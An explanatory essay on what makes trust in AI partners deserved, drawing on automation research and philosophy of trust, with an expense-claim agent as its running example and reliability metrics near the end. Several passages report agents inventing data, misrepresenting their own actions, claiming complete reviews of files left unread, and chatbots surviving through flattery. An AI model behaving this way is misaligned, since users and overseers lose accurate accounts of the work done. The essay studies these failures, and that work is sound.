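# Trustworthy human-AI partnerships: what makes trust in an AI partner deserved, and how it is kept and repaired

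## What is a human-AI partnership, and what does it mean to trust one?

A human-AI partnership is an arrangement in which at least one person and one AI system depend on each other's work to reach a result. A pilot can form one with an autopilot, a radiologist with a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan, or a programmer with a coding assistant. Researchers have studied trust in such machines since the 1980s. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that early studies found users following computer advice that was clearly wrong, and operators disregarding control systems whose information might have prevented accidents. Both errors persist now that AI systems write, plan and act on a person's behalf, and much of the later research is about how people can avoid them.

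An employee back from a work trip might give a folder of receipts to an AI agent and ask it to file the expense claim. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions such as opening files, filling in forms and sending messages. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, includes a reimbursement claim like this one. The agent must find the right amount in messy receipts, trace orders through an inbox and a bank account, adjust when an email arrives midway and changes the task, and notice an inconsistency that only the user can clear up. In mid-2026, the best model tested fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Agents handled individual clicks and commands well, but they lost track of constraints, skipped checks, and guessed when they should have asked the user.

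### Partners and tools

A spreadsheet is a tool that adds up whatever the employee types and does nothing until the next keystroke. With the expense agent, the employee needs the agent to read forty receipts and fill in the form, and the agent needs the employee to say which dinner was private and why the hotel bill doesn't match the card statement. Either can also act without being prompted. The employee may change the instructions halfway through, and the agent may stop to ask a question or file the form without asking.

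Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, call a human and an AI a team when they work towards a shared goal, have their own roles and depend on one another in some way. "Partnership" is a looser word because it leaves open whether the goal is shared. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, any assumption of shared goals needs examining. The report also emphasises "directability", meaning that each side can influence what the other does. On this view, no team member ever has complete control over the others.

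Many AI products fall short of this. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 recent works on AI that supports human decisions and concluded that the systems remain largely passive. In one of those studies, people who used a language model to find themes in a body of text still saw it as a tool because influence ran in only one direction. Samu and colleagues attribute the difference between tool and teammate to the interaction rather than the underlying model. That seems right, since the same model can answer one question in a chat window or spend an hour working in someone's expense account. Agents like those in the OSWorld test fall short in a different way, because they readily act on their own initiative but ask too few questions.

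In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, the computer scientists Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings (2021) define a human-AI partnership as trustworthy when three conditions hold. The humans and machines can rely on each other, they can organise themselves to use each other's strengths and make up for each other's weaknesses, and others can hold them accountable for their actions.

In this definition, the human and the AI rely on each other. An employee who adds a private dinner receipt to the folder spoils the partnership, however well the agent reads receipts. Ramchurn and colleagues mention a case from Haiti, where the Ushahidi project collected reports from the public to guide relief work. Some people misdescribed their situation to get resources sent to them.

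*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 professionals with four agent systems on the same 16 work tasks. The agents finished at least 88.3% faster and cost at least 90.4% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes hid this. Some invented data to produce a plausible result, and others couldn't read the files they were given and fetched different ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents take the steps a program can easily do and people take the steps where agents fall short. For the expense claim, the agent would convert currencies and fill in the form, and the employee would handle the crumpled taxi receipts, which works only if one of them notices which receipts are crumpled.

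Accountability is probably the hardest condition to meet. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a disaster-relief operation in which drones photograph an area, people and vision software label the pictures, other people pick targets for food drops, and planning software helps assign the flights. A mistake at any step can lose a package, but observers may see only the final output. They propose tracking data and decisions along the whole chain. The expense agent would need a log that shows who entered each figure and ties it to a receipt. Without one, if a hotel bill appears twice, the employee, the employer and the software company can each blame the others.

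### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The definition by Ramchurn and colleagues depends on the word "rely", which is easily confused with "trust" in ordinary speech. Research on automation distinguishes the two. Trust is an attitude in which the employee expects the agent to do what they depend on it for, and accepts the risk that it will not. Reliance is a behaviour, such as pressing "approve" or letting the agent file without checking its work. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the AI, and of those who build and run it, that make trust deserved.

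Trust involves risk. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the source of the most widely used definition, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The employee is vulnerable because they could end up out of pocket or have to explain a false claim filed in their name. If the finance office rechecked every line before paying and nobody minded mistakes, the employee could use the agent with hardly any trust.

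Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability, with the example of a boss who always punishes anyone who brings bad news. Employees don't risk telling this boss bad news because they can predict the punishment.

Trust and reliance are different because each can occur without the other. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), places trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Workload, time pressure, the effort of switching the machine on and people's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it. An employee who distrusts the agent may still let it file an expense claim just before the deadline, while another who trusts it may enter a single taxi fare by hand because that is quicker. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-cultural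 study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much after advice from either. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of trust, and survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do.

Trustworthiness comes apart from trust as well. People infer it from whatever cues they have, so a system can deserve trust and not get it, or get it without deserving it. (Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust a machine in the full human sense and that all such talk is really about reliance, though Everett and colleagues point out that people treat AI systems as things to be trusted or distrusted regardless.)

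### What trust rests on

Two lists of the grounds for trust recur in this literature, one for people and one for machines. In their work on trust between coworkers, Mayer and colleagues reduced many earlier proposals to three qualities that a truster looks for. *Ability* is skill within a particular domain, so a manager may trust a gifted analyst with the figures but not send them to meet an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the other wants to do the truster good, apart from any selfish profit motive. *Integrity* is the truster's perception that the other sticks to principles the truster finds acceptable, and it shows in consistency and in keeping one's word.

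Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor. A mentor who is able and honest but has no particular attachment to the protégé may hear about the protégé's mistake and use it to benefit the company at the protégé's expense. A well-meaning mentor without ability could seriously damage the protégé's career. A lack of any one quality can undermine trust, although Mayer and colleagues leave open how low each can be before trust is lost.

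Lee and See wanted an equivalent list for autopilots and process controllers. They took three terms from earlier experiments, *performance*, *process* and *purpose*, and matched the older lists, including Mayer and colleagues', to these terms.

| Mayer and colleagues, on people | Lee and See, on automation | A question for the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in a given domain | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | Does it read the amounts correctly? |
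| Integrity: keeping to principles the truster accepts | Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Does it take every figure from a receipt, or fill gaps with a guess? |
| Benevolence: wanting to do the truster good | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Did its makers design it to get employees repaid in full, or to keep the travel bill down? |

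Ability and performance correspond closely. The other two pairs match less closely because an autopilot has neither principles nor goodwill. It instead has a method that the operator can understand and a purpose that its designer intended. Asking about an AI's purpose therefore often means asking about the people who commissioned it. An employer might buy the expense agent to cut costs, for example, and the agent's purpose would then be clear but would not be the employee's.

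With language-model agents, integrity has regained something closer to its original meaning, because an agent reports in sentences on what it has done and a user can compare the report with its actions. An autopilot gives no such account. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users ran into when delegating work, counts 679 reports (10.3%) in which the agent misrepresented its own actions. In one, the user found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which includes whether people see it as sincere, and they think sincerity matters more now than it did for earlier algorithms.

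### Trust to do what?

Neither list specifies what the employee trusts the agent to do. It could be any of several separate things, such as reading amounts correctly, leaving out private purchases, holding the claim until the employee approves it, or keeping bank details off other websites. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that all trust in an AI is contractual trust, the belief that the AI will stick to a specific contract. The contract need not be legal or even spoken, but people can't sensibly discuss whether a person should trust an AI until they have specified the contract. Problems arise when a user assumes a contract that the developer never undertook, for instance that the agent checks each hotel against the company's price limit.

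In their definitions, H is the person, M the AI model and C the contract. M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C. H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. If H perceives no risk, H does not trust M. The trust is *warranted* if M's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing M's capability to maintain C would change H's trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted.

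Trusting an AI to be right can mean trusting it on some kinds of cases but not others. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that its errors fall mostly on one recognisable type of case, a user can trust the model on the other cases, even though its accuracy has not changed. Similarly, an expense agent that reads every printed receipt correctly and every handwritten one wrongly will be right half the time on a folder with equal numbers of each. An employee who has noticed the pattern can trust it with the printed receipts.

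The definition of warranted trust also suggests a way to test for it. Researchers can measure how much someone trusts the AI to keep a contract, make the AI better or worse at keeping it, and measure that trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust was warranted.

Suppose that for several months the employee has compared the agent's figures with the card statement, found that they agree, and come to trust the agent to copy amounts correctly. Then a software update makes the agent misread one receipt in five. The employee finds mismatches at the next comparison and trusts the agent less. The trust depended on the agent's ability to copy amounts, so it passes the test.

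A colleague trusts the same agent just as much, but because it is pleasant. It answers at once, asks how the trip went and apologises nicely. After the update it misreads one receipt in five but is as pleasant as before, so the colleague still trusts it just as much. That trust was unwarranted all along, even in the months when the agent made no mistakes, because it did not depend on whether the agent read receipts correctly.

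Jacovi and colleagues make the same point using the example of a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because well-funded projects can afford both, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. Studies have found that surface features affect trust. Lee and See collect findings that websites seemed more credible when they listed a street address and showed photographs of the organisation, and that a research article seemed more trustworthy when it included a formal portrait of the author. Samu and colleagues describe a "fluency trap" in recent work, in which conversational explanations that sounded human raised people's trust and confidence but also made them more likely to over-rely on the system.

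An agent's own reports can also be a poor reason to trust it, though this is less obvious. Suppose the employee trusts the agent because every claim comes with a note that all forty receipts have been checked. If the agent would write the same note without checking, the note is not much better a reason for trust than good manners. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents often would. In that study, agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap.

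Hardly anyone can degrade a working system to see how its users react, so outside the laboratory the test is mostly a thought experiment about causes. It also covers only trust in the AI. Jacovi and colleagues class trust in the developer as trust between people and leave it outside their account, while Tielman and colleagues list as an open problem whether trust in the AI can be separated from trust in its developer. The employee probably cannot separate them, because the company behind the agent decides when to release the update and whether to tell anyone that it reads receipts less well.

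### Deserved trust and more trust

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Earlier automation researchers called these misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give examples of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The employee over-relies by approving a claim that includes the hotel bill twice, and under-relies by spending an evening retyping forty amounts that were already correct. Under-reliance is easier to overlook because it only wastes time.

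Too much trust makes over-reliance more likely and too little makes under-reliance more likely, but trust alone doesn't determine how much people rely on an AI. The employee at ten to midnight may over-rely on the agent while trusting it very little. Over-reliance can also be reasonable. The National Academies committee cites the argument that it can make sense for a person to rely on an AI that performs worse than they would, if this frees their attention for something more important. An employee who accepts an occasional small error so they can spend the afternoon with a client has made a sensible choice, even though each error that gets through still counts as over-reliance.

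Designers should aim for trust that varies with what an agent can do, rather than for as much trust as possible. Suppose the agent fills in 100 lines and gets 90 right. An employee with complete trust approves all 100 and lets 10 errors through. A wary one who sends back 20 lines at random will, on average, catch 2 errors and reject 18 correct lines, so 8 errors still get through. Raising or lowering trust across the board only exchanges missed errors for needless rejections, or the reverse. A third employee knows that the agent struggles with handwriting, sends back the 12 handwritten lines, and catches all 10 errors with only 2 needless rejections. This employee does better than both because they trust the agent less where it is less reliable. Lee and See use the term resolution for how closely differences in trust match differences in a machine's capability.

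They therefore advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Following this advice takes effort, because people have to check an agent's work and learn its habits, and Tielman and colleagues doubt that the effort is worth it in every setting. The advice also conflicts with some commercial interests, since a friendlier tone may well win more trust at little expense without correcting any of the 10 wrong lines. Jacovi and colleagues call distrust desirable when an AI's actual shortcomings cause it. An AI that keeps every contract a user might care about may be too hard to build, and people can make good use of an imperfect one if they distrust it in the right places, such as on the handwritten receipts.

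## Can an AI be trusted, or only relied on?

Automation researchers would say the employee can trust the expense agent, but many philosophers would say the employee can only rely on it. These philosophers use "reliance" to mean depending on something and expecting it to come through, as when people rely on a chair to hold them or on the weather to stay mild. They think trust is reliance plus an extra element. They disagree about what that element is, but most of the candidates are things that people have and machines seem to lack.

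### What trust adds to reliance

Much of the discussion goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which describes trust as reliance on another person's good will towards oneself. Baier considers a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there. They no longer trust the other shoppers, but they may rely on those shoppers' fear of newly hired security guards. The shopkeeper is a mixed case, since customers can rely on his concern for his profits and may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while this costs him nothing.

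Trust also differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Baier notes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. A friend who passes on a secret, however, betrays the person who confided it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule that where betrayal is impossible, there is reliance without trust.

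Karen Jones argues in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996) that people who trust someone are optimistic about that person's good will and competence, and expect the person to respond favourably to the very thought of being counted on. A friend who keeps a secret only to stay out of trouble does not meet that expectation.

Katherine Hawley thought that trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment, whatever the trusted person's motives. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells her example of a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who eats the leftovers every day relies on the colleague to bring lunch but doesn't trust them to, because the colleague never committed to it. If the two regularly eat together and have discussed tomorrow's menu, that person may reasonably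 feel betrayed if the colleague brings no lunch. For Hawley, trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. A shelf can't make commitments, so someone whose vase breaks when the shelf collapses has no reason to feel betrayed.

### The case against trusting an AI

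In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI held that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that this is a mistake. Ryan breaks the main philosophical accounts of trust into parts. On these accounts, when A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable to what B does. Most accounts add that B could betray A and that A believes B has a suitable motive.

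Ryan grants that an AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability for trust. Passengers may be confident that a self-driving car will get them home, the car may be able to do it, and they will suffer if it fails.

Ryan then argues that a computer that won't start, a broken lift or a dog that tears up the sofa can disappoint us, but that it would be odd to accuse any of them of betrayal. Ryan also discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, because its programming gave it no other option.

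On an account like Jones's, to be trusted, an AI would have to care that somebody was counting on it. Ryan argues that programmers can make a system produce emotional responses, but that it feels nothing and its decisions do not matter to it. Other philosophers treat trust as an expectation about what the other party *ought* to do, so a trustee who fails can rightly be blamed. Ryan holds that an AI cannot bear moral responsibility, and that those who develop and use it are to blame for its failures.

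On the remaining account, the "rational" one, trusting another party means only predicting that it will perform. An AI can meet this standard, but Ryan denies that the account describes trust. In Ryan's counterexample, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can predict his behaviour without trusting him. People can also trust without a good record to go on, as when they sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before. Ryan concludes that the term "reliable AI" should replace "trustworthy AI".

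*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that patients can rely on a medical AI but cannot trust it, because it has no motives and cannot take on a doctor's obligation to a patient. A thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday can rely on her to do it again without trusting her, whereas a patient can trust the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years to help with a new pain. If a medical AI misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital.

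Hatherley worries about what happens when an AI diagnoses more accurately than any doctor. With a stethoscope, the doctor whom the patient trusts still makes the judgement. But a conscientious doctor would have to defer to the more accurate AI, so patients would come to depend on something that cannot be trusted rather than on a doctor they can trust.

The point about betrayal supports this argument less than it seems to. Unlike lifts, agents can report on their own work, and they sometimes misreport it, so a user could well feel lied to. Ryan would reply that the feeling is misplaced because the agent has no motives and no responsibility. The argument therefore depends mainly on that claim, which examples about lifts and dogs cannot support.

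Ryan also restricts the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific or limited tasks, because more general AI was still speculative in 2020. Today's agents do a much wider range of work. But Ryan's objection is that an AI has no feelings and cannot answer for what it does, and doing more kinds of task doesn't obviously change either. Jones left the question open: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." She was also willing to say that firms and government bodies have wills, in a generous sense. The dispute is then whether a system that files expense claims on its own is machinery or an artificial agent.

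### Trustworthiness without good will

People ask whether a particular self-driving car or factory robot is trustworthy, and the answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. They don't drop the question when they learn that the car has no feelings. Simion and Kelp argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) that this shows conditions for trustworthiness such as good will are too human-centred.

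Hawley's account of trustworthiness, which is based on commitments, seems easier to apply to machines, since one could say that designers commit a system to whatever they intend it to do. Simion and Kelp reject this too. They imagine a cancer-detecting AI that its designers never intended to detect the most common and simplest tumours. Because it does everything its design requires, it would be as trustworthy as a detector that finds those tumours. They also point out that, for Hawley, people can be trustworthy by making few commitments and keeping them. On that view, a self-driving car that refused every destination would be trustworthy.

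On their own account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and an AI gets its obligations from its functions. A thing can have two kinds of function. Its *design function* is what its makers intended it to do. Its *etiological function* is something useful that things of its kind did in the past and that helps explain why such things still exist. Hearts have the etiological function of pumping blood because pumping benefited the ancestors of the creatures that now have them. Knives have both kinds of function, since their makers intend them to cut and people keep making them because they cut.

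When a system's design function conflicts with its etiological function, the one that explains why systems of its kind exist, the etiological function takes priority. The faulty detector works as designed, but cancer detectors exist because they find tumours, so it malfunctions and is less trustworthy than the rival detector. Trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the context determines which tasks count and how strong the disposition has to be.

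The account gives a reason for the long lists of properties, such as safety, fairness and explainability, that governments and companies associate with trustworthy AI. A property belongs on the list for a particular system if the system needs it to serve its purpose. Simion and Kelp think that a credit-scoring AI probably needs to be explainable, because someone refused a mortgage needs to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic AI may not, since an explanation would help few laypeople understand a complicated diagnosis.

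This improves on treating the designers' plan as final, but it has its own difficulties. A new kind of agent has a design function but hardly any history, so for its first years the designers' intentions would again determine what it owes, and anything they forgot would be left out. An AI can also acquire the wrong function from its history. If people keep using a chatbot because it flatters them, flattery helps to explain why it still exists. Simion and Kelp could answer that flattery brings no real benefit, but somebody would then have to judge what counts as a benefit, which the history alone cannot settle. The account also still leaves out betrayal, because something can break a norm without wronging anybody, as a heart does when it beats irregularly. Simion and Kelp would probably accept this, since they deny that trustworthiness needs a human psychology, but a sceptic can still say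 that they have explained what it is for an AI to work properly without explaining trust.

Another reply revises Jones's definition for artifacts. Jones asked for responsiveness because competent people don't always use their competence. A babysitter who knows how to look after a child may spend the evening on the phone. On this argument, a machine cannot decide not to bother. The condition was there to deal with a human failing, so it is circular to include it in the definition of trustworthiness and then conclude that machines cannot be trustworthy. Without the condition, a trustworthy machine is one that is reliably competent, which means it does well in normal conditions and continues to do well when conditions change. Passengers could then ask whether a taxi driver was trustworthy before knowing whether the driver was a person or a program.

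The weak point is the premise that a machine that can do something will do it. The agents in the study of overclaiming could read files but often left required ones unread. Whatever the cause, being able to do the task did not ensure that they did it, as with the babysitter. A defender can fairly answer that an agent that skips files is not reliably competent, but "reliably competent" then means much the same as Ryan's "reliable", and the two sides disagree mainly about which word to use.

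Durán and Pozzi's survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) describes some weaker proposals. Some philosophers attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems, comparing them to the Berlin key, which helps get people to lock up because they cannot take it out of the lock without locking the door. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can carry responsibility. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a doctor begins to trust a system when she stops monitoring it. Durán and Pozzi object that people rely on many things without monitoring them, so it is unclear why no longer monitoring a system should turn reliance into trust.

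There is still some reason to want a word that means more than "reliable". Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network whose developers claimed it could identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure were correct, a judge who sentenced people by the shape of their noses would violate their rights. Measuring the network's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because it lies in what people would use the network for. In *Keep trusting!*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) accept that an account concerned only with evidence of performance can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from merely reliable AI. They still want to keep the notion of trustworthy AI, because the design and use of these systems involve values.

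### Trusting the people behind the system

If trust needs someone who can have good will, make commitments and take blame, the obvious candidates are the people who build and run the AI. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote in 2018 that "AI is not a thing to be trusted" and that people should use it to make their institutions more trustworthy. Margit Sutrop argued a year later that when people talk about trusting AI, they are really talking about trusting the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Ryan agrees. Users of the auction site eBay, for example, rely on its software to process payments and suggest items, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud.

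Philip Nickel has developed a subtler version for medicine, described by Durán and Pozzi. A hospital doctor who lets an AI estimate which patients are likely to need intensive care after surgery hands over some of her own discretion and expects the system to work as it should. Its makers have a duty to ensure that it does, so she trusts them *through* the system. Baier had already noticed the link between trust and discretion. A parent lets a babysitter decide how best to look after the child, within limits that most people understand without instruction. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple exceeds those limits, even if he means well. An AI agent with access to an inbox and a bank account also has a good deal of discretion, and the employee who uses it has to hope that its makers anticipated the ways it could overstep.

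Durán and Pozzi's main objection to placing all the trust in an AI's makers is that makers cannot anticipate everything. Many AI systems learn and adapt, and their developers may have had no way to foresee the behaviour that a user experiences as a breach. In response to a similar argument, Ryan says that companies should answer for their products anyway, and that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. That seems right about who should bear the blame, but it helps the user less before anything goes wrong. Trust in a careful developer is a reason to expect that somebody tested the expense agent and will fix its faults, but a much weaker reason to believe that the agent has read a particular taxi receipt correctly.

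It is also unclear whether the makers deserve the trust. A software company is like Baier's shopkeeper: customers can rely on its fear of lawsuits and lost subscriptions, but to trust it in Baier's sense they must also believe that it wants them not to be harmed. For the expense agent, this question applies separately to the company that trained the model, the company that sells the agent and the employer who bought it.

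People can easily lose sight of these companies when the system talks to them like a person. In *Trust and Uncertainties* (2025), Carina Newen, Emmanuel Müller and Albert Newen warn against giving chatbots the kind of trust that people give one another. They propose assessing an AI on several dimensions instead of seeking a single verdict. *How much trust does artificial intelligence deserve?*, TU Dortmund University's notice about the paper, lists six dimensions, including objective functionality, transparency, commitment, and the uncertainty of the underlying data and models. An AI's fluency in conversation is evidence about hardly any of them.

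### What makes reliance reasonable

Even philosophers who defend trust in AI accept that a system must first be reliable, but they disagree about how anyone could know that it is. Advocates of transparency hold that people have good reason to believe an AI's output when they can see how the system arrived at it. Advocates of *computational reliabilism* think sound methods and a record of dependable results are reason enough, even if nobody can see how the system works. Durán's survey sets out objections to both views, but Durán helped to develop reliabilism, so the survey is not quite neutral.

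Large neural networks can't be completely transparent, because no person or team could stop one mid-calculation, account for all its variables and work out its next step. Partial transparency is possible, and the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms: knowing how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and what happened in a particular run.

Durán and Pozzi illustrate partial transparency with Qualitative Input Influence, a method that measures how strongly particular inputs affect a model's output. In one example, a model put a 23-year-old man from Vietnam in the low-income class although he had $14,000 in capital gains. This was surprising, because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. The analysis showed that his marital status, relationship and education had mattered most, though an observer might have suspected bias against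 his origin.

Durán and Pozzi raise two objections. The first is that the tool that explains the model is also software, which may be biased or miss something, so users need a reason to believe its explanation. If that reason is another explanatory tool, the same doubt applies to it, and so on. The second is that seeing how a system reached an answer does not show that the answer is right. A program may show that it classified a mole as melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across, but the patient still doesn't know whether the mole is melanoma.

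Engineers could stop the regress by testing an explaining tool on models whose workings they already know, to see whether its explanations are correct. But the reason to trust the tool would then be its record of good results, which is the kind of evidence reliabilists appeal to. Transparency therefore seems to depend partly on reliabilism.

Reliabilists consider an AI reliable if it produces scientifically valid outputs more often than not. They look at technical evidence, such as error rates and whether the tests suited the purpose, at how the system embodies established scientific knowledge, and at how well its outputs survive debate among experts. Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a candidate treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers pointed out that the drug could increase herpes infections in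 some patients, and the BenevolentAI team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. This debate improved the grounds for using the result without anyone looking inside the system.

Reliabilism accounts poorly for rare, serious errors. A cancer-diagnosis system that is nearly always right remains reliable by definition even if it misses one patient's tumour, but her doctors may reasonably wonder whether to keep using it. Being right "more often than not" is also a very low bar for medicine. Durán and Pozzi describe a further problem, the "tyranny of the few", in which the few indicators people have about a system may count for too much because people seldom have all the relevant evidence.

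Another limit of a record is that it covers only the conditions in which people collected it. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a vehicle along a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but when Pomerleau turned the vehicle round, it swerved from one edge of the road to the other. He examined the network's internal units and found that it had learned to look for the ditch, which was now on the left. Its good record on the outward trip did not reveal the problem, but an inspection before the return trip could have.

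On ordinary days, then, an employee's better reason to rely on the expense agent is its good record. Some understanding of how the agent works matters most when something has changed, such as the receipt format or the software version. Whether AI systems' explanations help people judge their answers has to be tested by experiment.

### What depends on the answer

Ryan and Hatherley's view would change what regulators and companies say, and to some extent whom regulators pursue. Guidelines would drop terms such as "trustworthy AI" and ask for reliable systems and trustworthy organisations instead. Bryson expects malicious actors to escape liability by blaming a system's autonomy, and that defence sounds more plausible if everybody already speaks of the system as a party that people trust. Ryan and Hatherley's view also gives hospitals a reason to keep a doctor who answers to the patient, even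 after software becomes better than the doctor at diagnosis.

If Simion and Kelp are right, a company could not excuse a failure by showing that its product met the company's own specification. The faulty tumour detector would be untrustworthy even if it worked as designed. A single list of requirements for all AI would also be less useful to regulators, because a system's obligations to people would depend on what systems of its kind are for.

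If trust in an AI is really trust in its makers, a buyer should investigate them as closely as the software. The employer choosing an expense agent would want to know who tests each update, whether the vendor tells customers when performance drops, and who pays for a wrong claim.

The dispute also affects how freely a person may check an AI's work. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home but secretly follows the car, which seems to destroy the trust. People often hold back from checking a colleague's work for this reason. If an AI is only something to rely on, checking it cannot damage trust, and the employee can compare every figure with the card statement, losing only time. On Ryan and Hatherley's view, users have no reason to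 feel rude for checking an agent's work, even if its friendly manner makes them feel that way.

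## How reliable does an AI partner have to be?

An AI partner is reliable enough to work unchecked when checking its work would cost more than the failures the checks would catch. To apply this rule, the employee with the expense agent needs to know roughly how often the agent fails, what a failure costs and which claims are likely to go wrong. Developers usually publish only an average success rate, which shows how often the agent fails but not the other two.

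Unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), for which a version of the chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. It was raised by 26.7% of them, and it covered invented facts and citations as well as the time people spend checking for them. People named 2.3 concerns on average, and many who mentioned unreliability put something else first. In a separate count, 37% described unreliable AI as a threat to good decisions, and 79% of those spoke from experience, while 22% described AI as an aid to decisions. The study interviewed only active users, so it probably misses people who gave up on AI after bad experiences.

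### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose two agents each handle ten types of expense claim, and each gets 80% of claims right. The steady agent always fails on two types, claims in foreign currencies and claims for shared hotel rooms, and never on the other eight. The erratic agent has a 20% chance of failing on each claim, whatever its type.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for consistency that separates the steady agent from the erratic one. Researchers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's consistency is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0) scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent scores 1 on all ten tasks, so its average is 1. The erratic agent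 has p = 0.8 on every task, so its average is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

This formula replaces one in an earlier draft that wrongly gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. It still scores erratic agents a little too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent will succeed on all five runs of some tasks by luck, so it will score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

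An employee can learn to work around the steady agent by filling in the two difficult types of claim by hand. The erratic agent has the same one-in-five risk of getting any claim wrong, so the employee has to check all ten types or accept the errors.

The steady agent also has disadvantages. Its errors look the same each time, so an employee who never compares a claim with the card statement may take them for correct. Retrying doesn't fix them either. If the employee can quickly recognise a good claim, an erratic agent that is right 80% of the time will produce at least one good claim in three attempts 99.2% of the time, while the steady agent will get the currency wrong in all three.

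Software engineers choosing between current models may have to weigh average performance against consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents the same engineering tasks five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better on average, with full marks on 26.6% of runs against 23.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 in all five runs, whereas Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. An engineer who can run several attempts and test the results would do better with Opus, and one who needs a single attempt to be right would do better with Astra.

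### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other fields in which failures can kill people, where they found four recurring concerns. *Consistency* is whether a system behaves the same way each time. *Robustness* is whether it keeps working when conditions change, *predictability* is whether it can identify when it is likely to fail, and *safety* is how much harm it does when it fails. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

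| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps one would have to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
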